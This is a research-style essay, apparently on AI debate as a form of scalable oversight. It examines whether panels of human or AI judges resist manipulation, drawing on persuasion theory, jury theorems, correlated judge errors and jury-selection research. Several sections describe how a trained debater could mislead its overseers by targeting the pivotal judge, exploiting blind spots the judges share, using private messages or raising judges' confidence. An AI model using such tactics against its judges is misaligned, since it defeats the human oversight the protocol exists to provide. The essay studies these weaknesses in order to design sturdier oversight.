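|---|---|
| Reveals the truth | 33% |
| Sends everyone the same biased message | 67% |
| Sends coordinated private messages to members who consider when their vote matters | 75% |
| Sends coordinated private messages to members who don't | 89% |

Larger groups are vulnerable too. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) models an election in which voters have some information of their own. In a large electorate, public messages change nothing, because the voters' own information already leads the majority to the right answer. But coordinated private messages can produce any result the persuader wants, including the opposite of what informed voters would choose. In an example with 11 voters, the persuader gets its way 93% of the time. However, other patterns of voting are also possible, and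 this one relies on voters drawing subtle conclusions from how close the vote is. Few human judges would do that, so the theorem is more useful as a warning about private messages than as a forecast of how a panel would vote.

The gain from private messages can disappear if one voter has a veto. In *Information design for weighted voting*, Kerman and Tenev (2024) show that when voters take their messages at face value, public messages are the persuader's best choice if and only if there is a veto holder. In their example, a chief executive wants shareholders to approve an acquisition. When one shareholder holds three of the seven votes and four others hold one each, coordinated private messages succeed 92% of the time. If the large shareholder buys one more vote and so controls the outcome, success falls to 67%, the same as with a public message. A debate panel could give its presiding judge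 a veto for the same reason, but the debaters would then know which judge to target.

Bribery follows the same logic. In *Bribing Voters* (2007), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó describes an outsider who promises to pay each committee member only if that member's vote is decisive. If the payment is large enough, every member does better by voting the outsider's way, because the payment more than makes up for the bad decision if their vote is decisive, and they lose nothing if it isn't. Everyone therefore votes the outsider's way, so no vote is decisive and the outsider pays nothing.

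An AI debater that can only argue has no money to offer as a bribe. An outsider who pays members based on their votes must also learn how each one voted, which a secret ballot prevents. Bribery matters here mainly because it shows that an outsider can capture a panel without capturing a pivotal judge, since the cheapest set of bribes may leave the panel without one.

### Does an opponent change this?

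All of these models have one persuader, whereas a debate has two with opposite aims. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, find that if two such persuaders can each commission any study they like, the audience in nearly every case ends up learning everything that could affect its decision.

Either persuader can always run a study that reveals the truth, so neither will accept an outcome worse than the one they would get if the truth were known. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither can do better than that outcome either. If hiding something helped one side, the other would gain by exposing it. In the example with one winner and two losers, an opponent would reveal who the winner is, and the proposal would fail by two votes to one.

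This is good news for debate, but it doesn't guarantee a good result when there are several voters. Ravindran and Cui give an example in which two politicians compete for three votes and there are two equally likely states of the world. The third voter always prefers the first politician. The first voter slightly prefers the first politician in one state and strongly prefers the second politician in the other. The second voter has the same preferences with the states reversed. If nobody learns the state, the first two voters both choose the second politician, who wins. If everyone learns it, one of them always sides with the third voter, so the first politician wins in either state. The first two voters, who are a majority, are then worse off on average than if nobody had learned the state.

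The theorem also requires each persuader to have access to a study that would settle the matter, which debaters lack on a contested question. The authors show that competition can reduce what the audience learns when persuaders have only a limited range of studies. In the hospital debate, opposing debaters might bring out all the relevant facts about survival and age, but the judges would still disagree about values. The debaters would then compete through framing and emphasis, which the model leaves out. The model also assumes that every voter sees every result, so its reassurance doesn't extend to debates where debaters can address judges privately.

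### Does a panel become a one-judge court?

If both debaters know that C is the judge most likely to decide the outcome, both may write for C. Their arguments would then roughly cancel out, leaving X at 50%. The debate would center on whatever C cares about, and the other four judges would have to vote on arguments written for C.

The invented panel's verdict goes against C's vote about one time in four, so C does not decide the outcome alone. The debaters also have reason to spread their effort. After one argument has raised C's log-odds of voting for X by 1, X's chance of winning is 62%. A second argument of the same strength adds about 9 percentage points if it targets D, but only about 8 if it targets C again, because C already leans towards X. The debater for Y has the same reason to turn to B. With more than one argument each, the two sides would compete for B, C and D and mostly ignore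 A and E.

On a more polarised panel, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, C would be pivotal 81% of the time and the verdict would match C's vote in about 90% of debates. One argument aimed at C would raise X's chance of winning to 69%, close to the 73% it would reach if C were the only judge. So a majority panel protects against targeting only to the extent that its other members are open to persuasion. When the judges divide into two firm camps with one person between them, the panel is effectively a single-judge court. The debaters need to know who that person is, though, which is easier when the judges have a public record.

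### Briefs written for a swing justice

The United States Supreme Court is the closest real comparison. It has nine justices with long public records, it decides by majority, and both sides submit written arguments that every justice can read. This evidence is about human lawyers, and because their arguments are public, it applies only to tailoring that the whole panel can see.

Lawyers believe in aiming at the judge in the middle. The appellate lawyer Ben Feuer wrote in *Briefing in the US Supreme Court post-Kennedy* (Feuer, 2018) that for more than a decade, advocates in polarising cases designed their arguments to appeal above all to one justice, Anthony Kennedy. This is a practitioner's account, and it doesn't show that the approach worked.

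Researchers can try to measure whether lawyers write briefs this way. *Were Briefs in the Supreme Court Tariff Case Written with Specific Justices in Mind?* (Feldman, 2026) splits 44 briefs from the litigation over President Trump's emergency tariffs into segments and compares the wording of each segment with a profile of each justice's typical language. The comparison includes a benchmark for the swing justices, those nearest the court's ideological centre. If lawyers target them, the briefs should resemble those justices' language more than chance would predict. But a brief about the text of a statute will sound like a justice who cares about statutory text, whoever its author had in mind. The method also can't show whether targeting wins votes, and Feldman doesn't claim that it can.

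Citations may also show lawyers aiming at a particular justice. SCOTUSblog counted the authorities in all 191 briefs that the parties filed in the court's 2024 term and found that they cited Chief Justice John Roberts more than any other justice, on 437 pages. Lawyers may have been flattering a justice near the centre, but the count could equally reflect that Roberts has led the court since 2005 and has written many of the opinions that lawyers need to cite.

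It has also become less clear which justice to target. Good Morning America (2025) reported that after Roberts, the justices most often in the majority in the previous term's narrowly divided cases were Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Neil Gorsuch. A brief written for one of these four plausible targets may do little to persuade the others. The justice in the middle can also change with the area of law, as the median voter theorem would suggest when the justices differ on more than one dimension.

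In *Super Medians*, Epstein and Jacobi (2008) argue that the median justice should in theory be powerful, but some medians have had far more control over the court's decisions than others. The invented panels show one way this could happen, since C's chance of being pivotal rises from 51% to 81% when the other judges become firmer.

There is better evidence that the same public argument can carry different weight with different justices. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) studied briefs that outside groups file to support one side. When both sides had about the same number of these briefs, the power of the groups behind them was a useful signal to the justices, and the effect of powerful liberal groups depended on a justice's own ideology. A lawyer could use this by choosing allies with a particular justice in mind, but the finding doesn't show that lawyers do so or gain by it.

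Together, these findings are decent evidence that advocates try to write for the swing justice, but weak evidence that doing so helps them. This is roughly consistent with the arithmetic for public argument, because a brief that pleases one justice can annoy another. A debater that could speak to each judge separately would not have that problem, and the Supreme Court evidence can't show how well it would do.

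### No one has trained debaters against a panel

No published experiment appears to have trained AI debaters against a panel of differing judges. Kenton and colleagues took all eight votes on each debate from one AI judge. Carro and colleagues put debates before groups of judges, including AI panels of three and seven, but their debaters had no training in debate and knew nothing about what the judges believed, so they could not have aimed at a median judge, either deliberately or by habit. The claim that AI debaters would learn to do this rests on the arithmetic above, on theory and on the behaviour of human advocates.

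Whether debaters learn to target the pivotal judge would depend partly on how designers turn votes into reward. If a debater earns the full reward for winning a majority, its best target on the invented panel is C. Under the vote-share reward that Kenton and colleagues used, its best target is D, whose vote moves slightly more. The difference between C and D is small here, but on a polarised panel a majority reward would make C far more valuable than any other judge.

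Targeting one judge would also depend on what the debater can find out about the panel. If designers draw a fresh panel for each debate and reveal nothing about its members, training can only teach a debater to write for the typical middle of the judge pool. To aim at a particular median judge, it would need a clue about who is on the panel, such as a name, a past verdict or a judge's question during the debate.

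## Does adding judges protect the verdict?

Adding judges may help protect the verdict from a debater that targets one of them, because each judge on a larger panel is less likely to be pivotal. The panel should also be right more often than a single member, because judges who make different mistakes can outvote each other's errors. The size of this gain depends on how different their mistakes are, which a debater can influence.

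### The Condorcet jury theorem

The mathematical case for large panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each of n judges (an odd number) picks it with the same probability p, and that the judges err independently. To get the chance that the majority is right, add up

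C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly k of them are right.

If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the panel grows. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet used this result to argue that wider participation makes correct decisions more likely. If p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right, so a single judge is best. The table gives the majority's chance of being right.

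| Number of judges | Each judge right 60% of the time | Each judge right 51% of the time | Each judge right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 51% | 43% |
| 9 | 73% | 52% | 38% |
| 25 | 85% | 54% | 31% |

The 51% column represents an argument that works on every judge. A style trick as strong as those Liu and colleagues tested would pull a judge who is right 60% of the time down to about 51%. A lone judge's accuracy would fall by nine percentage points, and the accuracy of a panel of nine would fall by about 21. A trick a little under twice as strong would bring each judge down to 45%, and the panel would then be right less often than a lone judge. So a panel corrects mistakes that judges make separately, but it amplifies the effect of an argument that misleads all of them.

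### What can "accuracy" mean on a contested question?

The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. People don't agree on a correct answer to the hospital question, so a designer who wants to call a panel accurate has to choose a stand-in for one.

One candidate for the standard of a correct verdict is the majority view of the whole judge pool. If 60% of a large pool favours X, a judge drawn at random agrees with the pool's majority 60% of the time, and the majority of nine such judges does so 73% of the time. The theorem is then about sampling, and more judges help because a larger sample represents the pool better. But the designer also has to decide when to measure the pool's view. If the standard is what the pool would think after hearing the debate, a trick that works on everyone sways the pool as well as the panel, so the manipulated verdict counts as accurate.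 If the standard is what the pool thought beforehand, a good argument that changes people's minds counts as a source of error.

Another candidate is what people would conclude with full knowledge and unlimited time, which Irving and Askell call reflective equilibrium. This is closer to what most people mean by a right answer, but nobody can observe it, so a designer can't tell whether p is above or below one half, and therefore whether extra judges help or hurt. It also may not be a single answer. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), a workshop proposal, describes human values as hidden, dependent on context, different across people and cultures, and changing over time.

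Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only questions with verifiable answers. They point out that an experiment on subjective questions could show whether debate shifts judges' beliefs, but not whether it improves their judgment. They plan to study those questions separately, with measures such as bias and fairness.

The theorem is of little use for the hypothetical hospital panel, because that panel picks X half the time and so is right half the time whichever answer is correct.

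### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

An argument that fools every judge in some debates and is absent from others also violates the assumption that judges err independently, because they all do badly on the same debates. Errors that judges tend to make together are called correlated. Judges can make correlated errors without a debater's influence, for example because they grew up with the same assumptions or, if they are AI models, learned from similar data.

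A standard formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err together. The formula comes from the variance of the panel's average error across questions. That variance is proportional to 1/n for n independent judges and to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n for correlated ones. The effective number of votes is the size of the independent panel with the same variance. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r. If r is 0.2, even a thousand judges count for fewer than five independent ones.

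Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and accuracy meant agreement with their majority label. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%.

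All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The last four judges together added 0.22 effective votes, and cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. Human annotators had more effective votes, between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three datasets Kohli used. This suggests people's errors overlap less, but the comparison is rough because the annotators' own majority defined what counted as an error.

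Other studies of AI judges also found little gain from adding votes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% with one, three and five votes from the same small model. The error correlation between repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the models in that family and about 0.7 for a stronger family. At those correlations, the eight votes that Kenton and colleagues took from one judge would be worth about 1.05 to 1.4 independent votes. Repeated sampling gives a smoother reward but adds almost no protection against a weakness in the judge.

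Using judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from three companies. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the effective-number formula, the three were worth 1.4 votes. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models was worth 3.8, yet its majority was slightly less accurate (91.5% against 93.3%). The effective number measures how much separate evidence a panel has, and a panel of weak judges can have plenty of it and still be wrong more often.

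These measurements probably understate the danger in a debate, since the researchers did not choose the questions to fool the judges. Training rewards a debater for finding arguments that mislead most of a panel at once, so r should be higher against a trained debater than in ordinary use. Even a low r doesn't prove that a panel is safe, because Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. A debater that targeted only a few swing judges might produce the same pattern.

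Nobody can calculate r for the hospital question, because r is a correlation between errors and there is no agreed list of errors. Designers could measure how often judges agree, but that wouldn't show whether the judges share a bias or simply a value.

### Judges who think about when their vote matters

The jury theorem also assumes that judges vote for whichever answer their own evidence favours. Economists have shown that a careful judge might not, though their work is mostly theory about ideally rational jurors and none of it concerns AI debates.

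*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) traces this line of research to David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who showed in 1996 that sincere voting is not always an equilibrium, because a voter can sometimes do better by voting differently. As with the committee that voted on the car ban, being pivotal is evidence, in this case about what the other voters know.

In an invented example, three judges vote by majority on whether an argument is sound. The argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each judge examines it alone, finds the flaw in a flawed argument 40% of the time, and imagines a flaw in a sound one 10% of the time. A judge who finds nothing should think the argument 60% likely to be sound. But if the other two vote according to what they find, this judge's vote matters only when they disagree, which means one of them has found or imagined a flaw. Such a split occurs with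 18% of sound arguments and 48% of flawed ones. If the other two are split and this judge has found nothing, the argument is 64% likely to be flawed, so the judge should vote against it.

If all three judges always followed this reasoning, they would vote "flawed" every time and their votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, a judge who finds no flaw votes "flawed" about 12% of the time. The panel is then right 67% of the time, compared with 66% if every judge votes on what they saw. So strategic voting does not necessarily make the verdict less accurate.

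The consequences can be worse under a unanimity rule. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that when a conviction must be unanimous, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) summarises this result. Suppose twelve jurors must all agree to convict, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each juror's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Each juror wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not.

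A juror with evidence of innocence is pivotal only if the other eleven have voted to convict. If those eleven voted on their own evidence, the odds of guilt are still about 4,800 to 1 after counting the twelfth juror's evidence, so that juror should vote to convict too. Every juror can reason this way, so in equilibrium those with evidence of innocence vote to convict about 82% of the time.

| Votes needed to convict, out of twelve | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
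|---|---|---|
| Seven | 4% | 88% |
| Twelve | 21% | 52% |

The 21% rises towards 23% as the jury grows. Unanimity does worse on both counts here, although it is meant to protect the innocent.

Unanimity does not always have this defect, as *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) shows. The rule lets the most doubtful voter decide, which is sometimes appropriate. In the example of the three judges, requiring all of them to call the argument sound makes the panel right 76% of the time, and each judge does best under that rule by voting on what they saw. A report of a flaw is strong evidence in that example, so it makes sense to let one report decide.

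Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory on people in 2000. Groups of three or six decided a question structured like a jury trial, by majority or unanimity, in some cases after a straw poll. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Contrary to the theory's prediction about groups, however, larger unanimous groups did not convict the innocent more often.

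Peter Coughlan replies in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) that real juries also talk before they vote. Jurors who want the same outcome gain nothing by hiding evidence from each other, so they can pool it in a straw poll instead of guessing what the others saw. They can then all vote for the verdict it supports. But this depends on jurors agreeing about how much proof a conviction needs. On the hospital panel, A and E want different outcomes even when they accept the same facts, so each has a reason to distort what they tell the others.

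Discussion can mislead even honest jurors. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) models jurors who each start with some pieces of a common pool of evidence and disclose what they hold in rounds. If each starts with very few pieces, the evidence for the less supported answer can win everyone over, which ends the discussion. If they start with more, jurors on the other side reply with their own evidence, and the decision switches back to the better-supported answer. Discussion in the model almost always ends within two rounds.

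Strategic voting should matter little when every judge reads the same transcript, because the other judges' votes reveal little that a judge hasn't already seen. It matters more when judges bring their own expertise or question the debaters separately. A debater could then make claims about what the other judges must have seen, which a judge could not check before voting.

### Panels judging AI debates

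The evidence on panels judging AI debates comes mainly from Carro and colleagues, whose human study had 507 participants in five experiments. They simulated voting panels by taking people who had judged the same debate separately, grouping them afterwards into 72 sets of three, and working out what each group's verdict would have been. In other experiments, people discussed the debate online in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, or exchanged short messages with two AI models.

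| How the judges decided | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Three votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Discussion made no reliable difference to accuracy in either format. The gap between 57.6% for one judge and 62.5% for a majority of three overstates the benefit of voting, because the one-judge figure comes from a single experiment while the groups of three drew on several. Across the pooled debate and deliberation data, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so a majority of three added only about one point. With three independent judges of that accuracy, the majority would have been right about 67% of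 the time. There were only 72 groups, so the margin of error is about eleven points either way, and the data are consistent with both no benefit and the full benefit the theorem predicts.

Confidence-weighted voting had the highest accuracy, and judges' confidence was informative. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But persuasion can raise confidence without improving judgment. With a single AI adviser, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Discussion among people raised confidence from 66 to 71 and did not change accuracy. A debater trained against a confidence-weighted panel would be rewarded for making its supporters more confident as well as for winning votes. No debater in this experiment had a chance to learn to do that.

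The experiment also did not test targeting. The debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, did not know what the judges believed, and each argued for the statement the researchers had assigned to it, so neither could pick the side that suited the panel. Carro and colleagues describe their findings as evidence about average cases rather than the worst case a debater could produce.

Panels of AI judges did worse. Going from three judges to seven moved accuracy from 53.8% to 56.3% under majority voting and from 55.3% to 62.1% under confidence-weighted voting, but neither difference was statistically reliable. The set-up partly explains this. The researchers instructed each AI judge to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, and built every panel so that one camp outnumbered the other by a single judge. The false camp had the majority in half the panels, and judges mostly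 voted with their assigned belief, so accuracy was bound to stay near 50% whether the split was two to one or four to three. The experiment is a fair test of panels with a built-in shared bias, but not of panels of independent judges.

Discussion among AI judges had more effect, and whether it helped depended on the panel's makeup. Panels of seven copies of the same model became slightly less accurate, falling from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Mixed panels of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges on mixed panels used different models and were also given different personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Forcing three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

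The copies tended to conform. In groups of three that were free to disagree, judges in the minority switched sides 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. Minority judges who were right switched more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7%). In mixed panels, minority judges who were wrong switched more often. A debater that wins a bare majority of a panel of copies before the discussion can therefore expect some of the remaining judges to switch to its side during it.

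In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found the same loss of independence among AI agents that answered questions instead of judging a debate. After reading each other's responses, three copies of a model had roughly one independent opinion between them. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when the agents reconsidered alone. Claims about a speaker's past accuracy swayed the agents more than claims about professional status. If human judges defer in the same way, a debater facing judges who can talk to each other might do better by persuading the judge the others trust than the judge whose position is in the middle.

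### Debate by jury

The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist on the institute's alignment team, proposes a partial remedy called debate-by-jury, in which a jury of people oversees each debate. The argument starts with a lone judge who makes systematic errors. A debater can exploit those errors without arguing badly, by steering the debate towards topics on which that judge is likely to go wrong.

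Adding judges makes a verdict harder to steer when the judges go wrong on different topics. Suppose each judge has blind spots covering a tenth of the claims a debater might raise. One claim in ten will then work on a single judge. With nine judges whose blind spots are unrelated, a claim must fall into the blind spots of at least five to win a majority, which happens for about one claim in 1,100.

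The protection fails when jurors share blind spots. If one claim in fifty fools nearly everybody, that claim works as well on nine hundred jurors as on one. A capable debater that can consider a few hundred claims before speaking will probably find several like it. Voudouris accepts this limit and warns that pooling can amplify shared biases instead of correcting them, as the jury theorem implies when each juror's chance of being right is below one half.

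The experiment by Carro and colleagues is an early test of the proposal. Its results for AI judges fit the warning, since majority voting preserved any error that most of the judges had been told to hold. Its results for human judges are weaker evidence because the debaters did not steer the jury, so the small gain from voting doesn't show whether a jury would resist a debater that did.

Designers could respond by choosing jurors who differ from one another, but they would need to know which differences matter. On factual questions, they can check whether two kinds of juror get the same test questions wrong, but they have no such check on contested questions. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), an overview of where human supervision fails, treats biased judgment and contested values as separate problems, and a jury as a remedy only for bias. If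 every juror in the hospital debate had once worked as a nurse, they might all reject priority by age. A designer could not tell from their votes whether the nurses shared a blind spot or had learned something on the ward that other people miss.

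## Can anyone tell in advance how a judge will decide?

A debater facing a panel of former nurses only needs to predict that they will vote against priority by age. It does not need to know whether they share a blind spot or an insight. Any tactic that singles out a judge depends on such a forecast. American trial lawyers have long made these forecasts about jurors, and researchers have checked some of them. The evidence, which concerns people rather than AI debaters, suggests that a stranger's verdict is hard to predict from age, sex or occupation, and easier to predict from their opinions on the subject of the case.

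### How lawyers choose a jury

Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025), in *Down to the Last Strike*, describe the procedure in Florida, which is typical of many states.

1. Officials draw a pool of residents at random and send them to the courtroom in a numbered order.
2. The judge questions them, and then the lawyers for both sides ask follow-up questions.
3. The judge removes people who cannot serve or cannot be fair, sometimes at a lawyer's request. This is a strike for cause, and it needs a reason the judge accepts.
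4. Each side may then remove a few more people without giving a reason. These are peremptory strikes. Each side gets three for minor offences, six for most felonies and ten when the defendant could face life in prison.
5. The first six people left in the pool become the jury. Most other states seat twelve.

Both lawyers know which potential juror is next in line, so a lawyer who uses a peremptory strike is in effect predicting that the person removed would be worse for the client than the next one. In one large county, peremptory strikes removed 21% of the pool. Judges removed 31% for cause, lawyers' requests removed another 5%, and 20% sat on a jury. Lawyers may not strike anyone because of race, sex or national origin, though courts have struggled to enforce this.

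Lawyers made these forecasts by instinct until social scientists joined in. Their first big case was the 1972 trial of the Harrisburg Seven, antiwar activists accused of crimes including a plot to kidnap Henry Kissinger. Cleary's *Scientific Jury Selection* recounts how a team working for the defence surveyed more than 1,000 residents of Harrisburg, a conservative Pennsylvania city where polling suggested that eight in ten registered voters held views unfavourable to the defendants. The team profiled the residents most and least likely to sympathise, and the defence used the profile to pick jurors. The jury deadlocked on most charges and convicted only on a minor one of smuggling letters out of prison.

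One trial can't show that the profile worked, since a different jury might also have deadlocked. Still, consultants built an industry on the method, which they call scientific jury selection. Lat writes in *Why Jury Consultants Are Now Essential In High-Stakes Trials* that a firm today might survey thousands of residents and then stage a mock trial before 50 to 100 paid participants.

### How good are the forecasts?

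Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond tested the effect of lawyers' jury strikes directly in the late 1970s. Working with a federal court in Illinois, they formed shadow juries for 12 criminal trials from people the lawyers had struck or not needed. Kostyshak and Sukhatme report that peremptory strikes appeared to have changed the verdict in at least one of the trials. Twelve trials are too few to estimate how often strikes change verdicts, and shadow jurors may be more willing to convict because they know their vote won't send anyone to prison.

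Cleary reports from earlier reviews that jurors' characteristics explain 5% to 15% of the variation in verdicts. In a 1980 experiment, 367 actual jurors heard four recorded trials of about 25 minutes each, and their backgrounds and attitudes together explained 5% to 16% of the variation in the verdicts they preferred. Even shares this small can help a forecaster. If verdicts split evenly, guessing is right half the time, while a forecaster who explains 5% of the variation can be right up to 61% of the time, and one who explains 15% up to 69%.

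Demographic traits predict verdicts poorly because their effect changes from case to case. Cleary finds no consistent effect of occupation, sex, income, religion or age across trials. Even a personality trait such as believing that the world is just can lead one juror to punish the defendant and another to blame the victim. Patterns can be clearer within a single case. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, & Attorney Preferences* (Lehmann and Smith) compared jurors who had heard the same case and found that those with higher incomes, more education or stronger religious belief leaned more towards the prosecution. So a profile fitted to one case can work there but carries over poorly to others. Trial lawyers did no better than undergraduates in studies of jury selection that Cleary reviews. *Scientific Jury Selection* (Diamond, 1990) credits jury consultants'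 methods with modest success.

Better evidence comes from jury pools, which are filled at random. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, studied more than 700 felony cases from two Florida counties, with pools of about 27 people. Juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared, even if that person never sat on the jury, possibly because a prosecutor who uses a strike on the Black member has one fewer for white members who also favour the defence. But the finding concerns whole juries, and knowing a pool's make-up doesn't help much in predicting how any one member will vote.

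In *Race, Gender, and Juries*, Flanagan (2018) found signs of the same strategy in North Carolina. When the defendant was Black, each additional prosecution strike was correlated with a conviction rate 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points higher, though the strikes may not have caused the increase.

Kostyshak and Sukhatme test lawyers' forecasts more directly by comparing cases in which the defence used all six of its strikes against prospective jurors with cases in which it used five. A lawyer who used all six may have wanted a seventh, while one who stopped at five was presumably content with the remaining jurors. The two groups of cases looked much alike in the charges, the evidence and the defendants' backgrounds, but defendants whose lawyers had run out of strikes were more likely to be convicted. Black defendants accounted for the difference, with a conviction rate about 19 percentage points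 higher when their lawyers had run out. If lawyers couldn't read jurors at all, running out of strikes should not predict a conviction. This is good evidence that lawyers can predict something about how jurors will decide, although it comes from 567 cases in one county and gives no accuracy rate for individual jurors.

### What changed when Arizona ended peremptory strikes

Arizona became the first US state to abolish peremptory strikes on January 1, 2022. If lawyers had only been guessing which jurors to strike, ending the practice should have made no systematic difference to verdicts.

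At first sight, jury outcomes changed little after Arizona ended peremptory challenges. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared 2019 with 2022 in Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live. Juries deadlocked in 27 of 409 criminal trials before the change and 13 of 195 after it, just under 7% both times. They convicted on 81.9% of charges before and 79.0% after. McMurdie, an appeal judge, had petitioned for the reform and so had a stake in its success.

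The average stayed steady, but conviction rates shifted between groups. *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* (Halper and Kashner, 2024) compares Maricopa County with New Mexico, which kept peremptory strikes. Before the reform, Hispanic defendants in Maricopa County were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to be convicted by a jury. Afterward they were about 6 points less likely, while New Mexico's gap stayed flat. The estimated effect of the reform is 13 points (95% interval roughly 3 to 23). Halper and Kashner inferred ethnicity from surnames and had no data on the jurors, so they can't tell which strikes had tilted the juries.

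They also can't completely isolate the effect of the strikes. Arizona encouraged written questionnaires at the same time, gave lawyers more time for questions and told judges to stop coaxing doubtful jurors into promising to be fair. Later in 2022 it raised jurors' pay. Any of these changes might have affected who sat on juries.

The Florida and Arizona results both imply that lawyers' strikes carry information about how jurors will vote, though they seem to support opposite policies. Kostyshak and Sukhatme suggest that more strikes would help Black defendants in Florida, while Hispanic defendants in Arizona did better with none. Who benefits depends on which side uses the information better.

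### Consultants against machine learning

*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, January 2026) tested forecasts of individual verdicts. Its 410 mock jurors, recruited online, each filled in a questionnaire about their background, experience and opinions, read a summary of a case about an allegedly unfair dismissal, and chose the plaintiff, the defence or neither. Three professional jury consultants saw the questionnaires and the case but not the verdicts, and predicted which side each juror would favour.

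The researchers trained two standard models on 273 of the jurors: a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts that a person will vote as the most similar people did. The table shows how each forecaster did on the other 137 jurors. The first row is a baseline calculated from the study's published error rates.

| Forecaster | Verdicts predicted correctly |
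|---|---|
| Always naming the more popular side | about 57% |
| Three consultants, by majority | 69.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour model | 79.6% |
| Random forest | 81.8% |

The random forest was more accurate than the consultants by 6 to 20 points (95% interval). It was right about 21 jurors whom the consultants got wrong, and they were right about four whom it got wrong.

Both models' accuracy came almost entirely from jurors' opinions, and adding race and gender did not change it. The most useful questions included whether diversity initiatives give some groups an unfair advantage and which side would have a harder time convincing the juror. The second question comes close to asking for the verdict.

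Murthy and colleagues' statement that the models and consultants worked from identical information is true only of the questionnaires. The models had also seen 273 verdicts in the same case, and the consultants had seen none. The study covered only one case, and its jurors read a summary instead of sitting through a trial and never discussed the case with each other. The researchers also excluded jurors who favoured neither side, which makes forecasting easier and leaves out the people a debater would most want to find.

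### From jurors to the judges of AI debates

A juror usually serves on one case, after lawyers have had a short time to ask questions. A paid judge of AI debates may leave thousands of recorded verdicts. Verdicts are also harder to fake than answers to questions. Lat describes "stealth jurors", who hide their opinions to get onto a case, but a judge who hides a leaning in conversation will still show it by voting.

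A long record also makes the forecast more precise. Suppose a judge favours the greatest total benefit in 70% of debates where total benefit conflicts with equal treatment. An observer could estimate that rate to within about 18 percentage points after 25 such debates, and to within about 4.5 after 400. A debater that repeatedly meets a judge it can recognise might not need the record, because it can learn the judge's unrecorded leanings from its training scores alone.

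Past verdicts help predict a judge's decision only if they concern similar questions. The models in the dismissal study learned from people judging the same case, and the jury research suggests that a pattern fitted to one kind of case often fails on another. A judge's votes on school funding may be little help in predicting their vote on intensive-care beds. A debater in training has an advantage, though, because designers may run the same question many times.

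If each debate used new, anonymous judges, debaters would lose most of this information. They could learn only what the pool tends to like, which predicts little about any one judge when the pool is large and varied. This is the strongest reason to doubt that debaters will forecast judges as well as the models forecast jurors.

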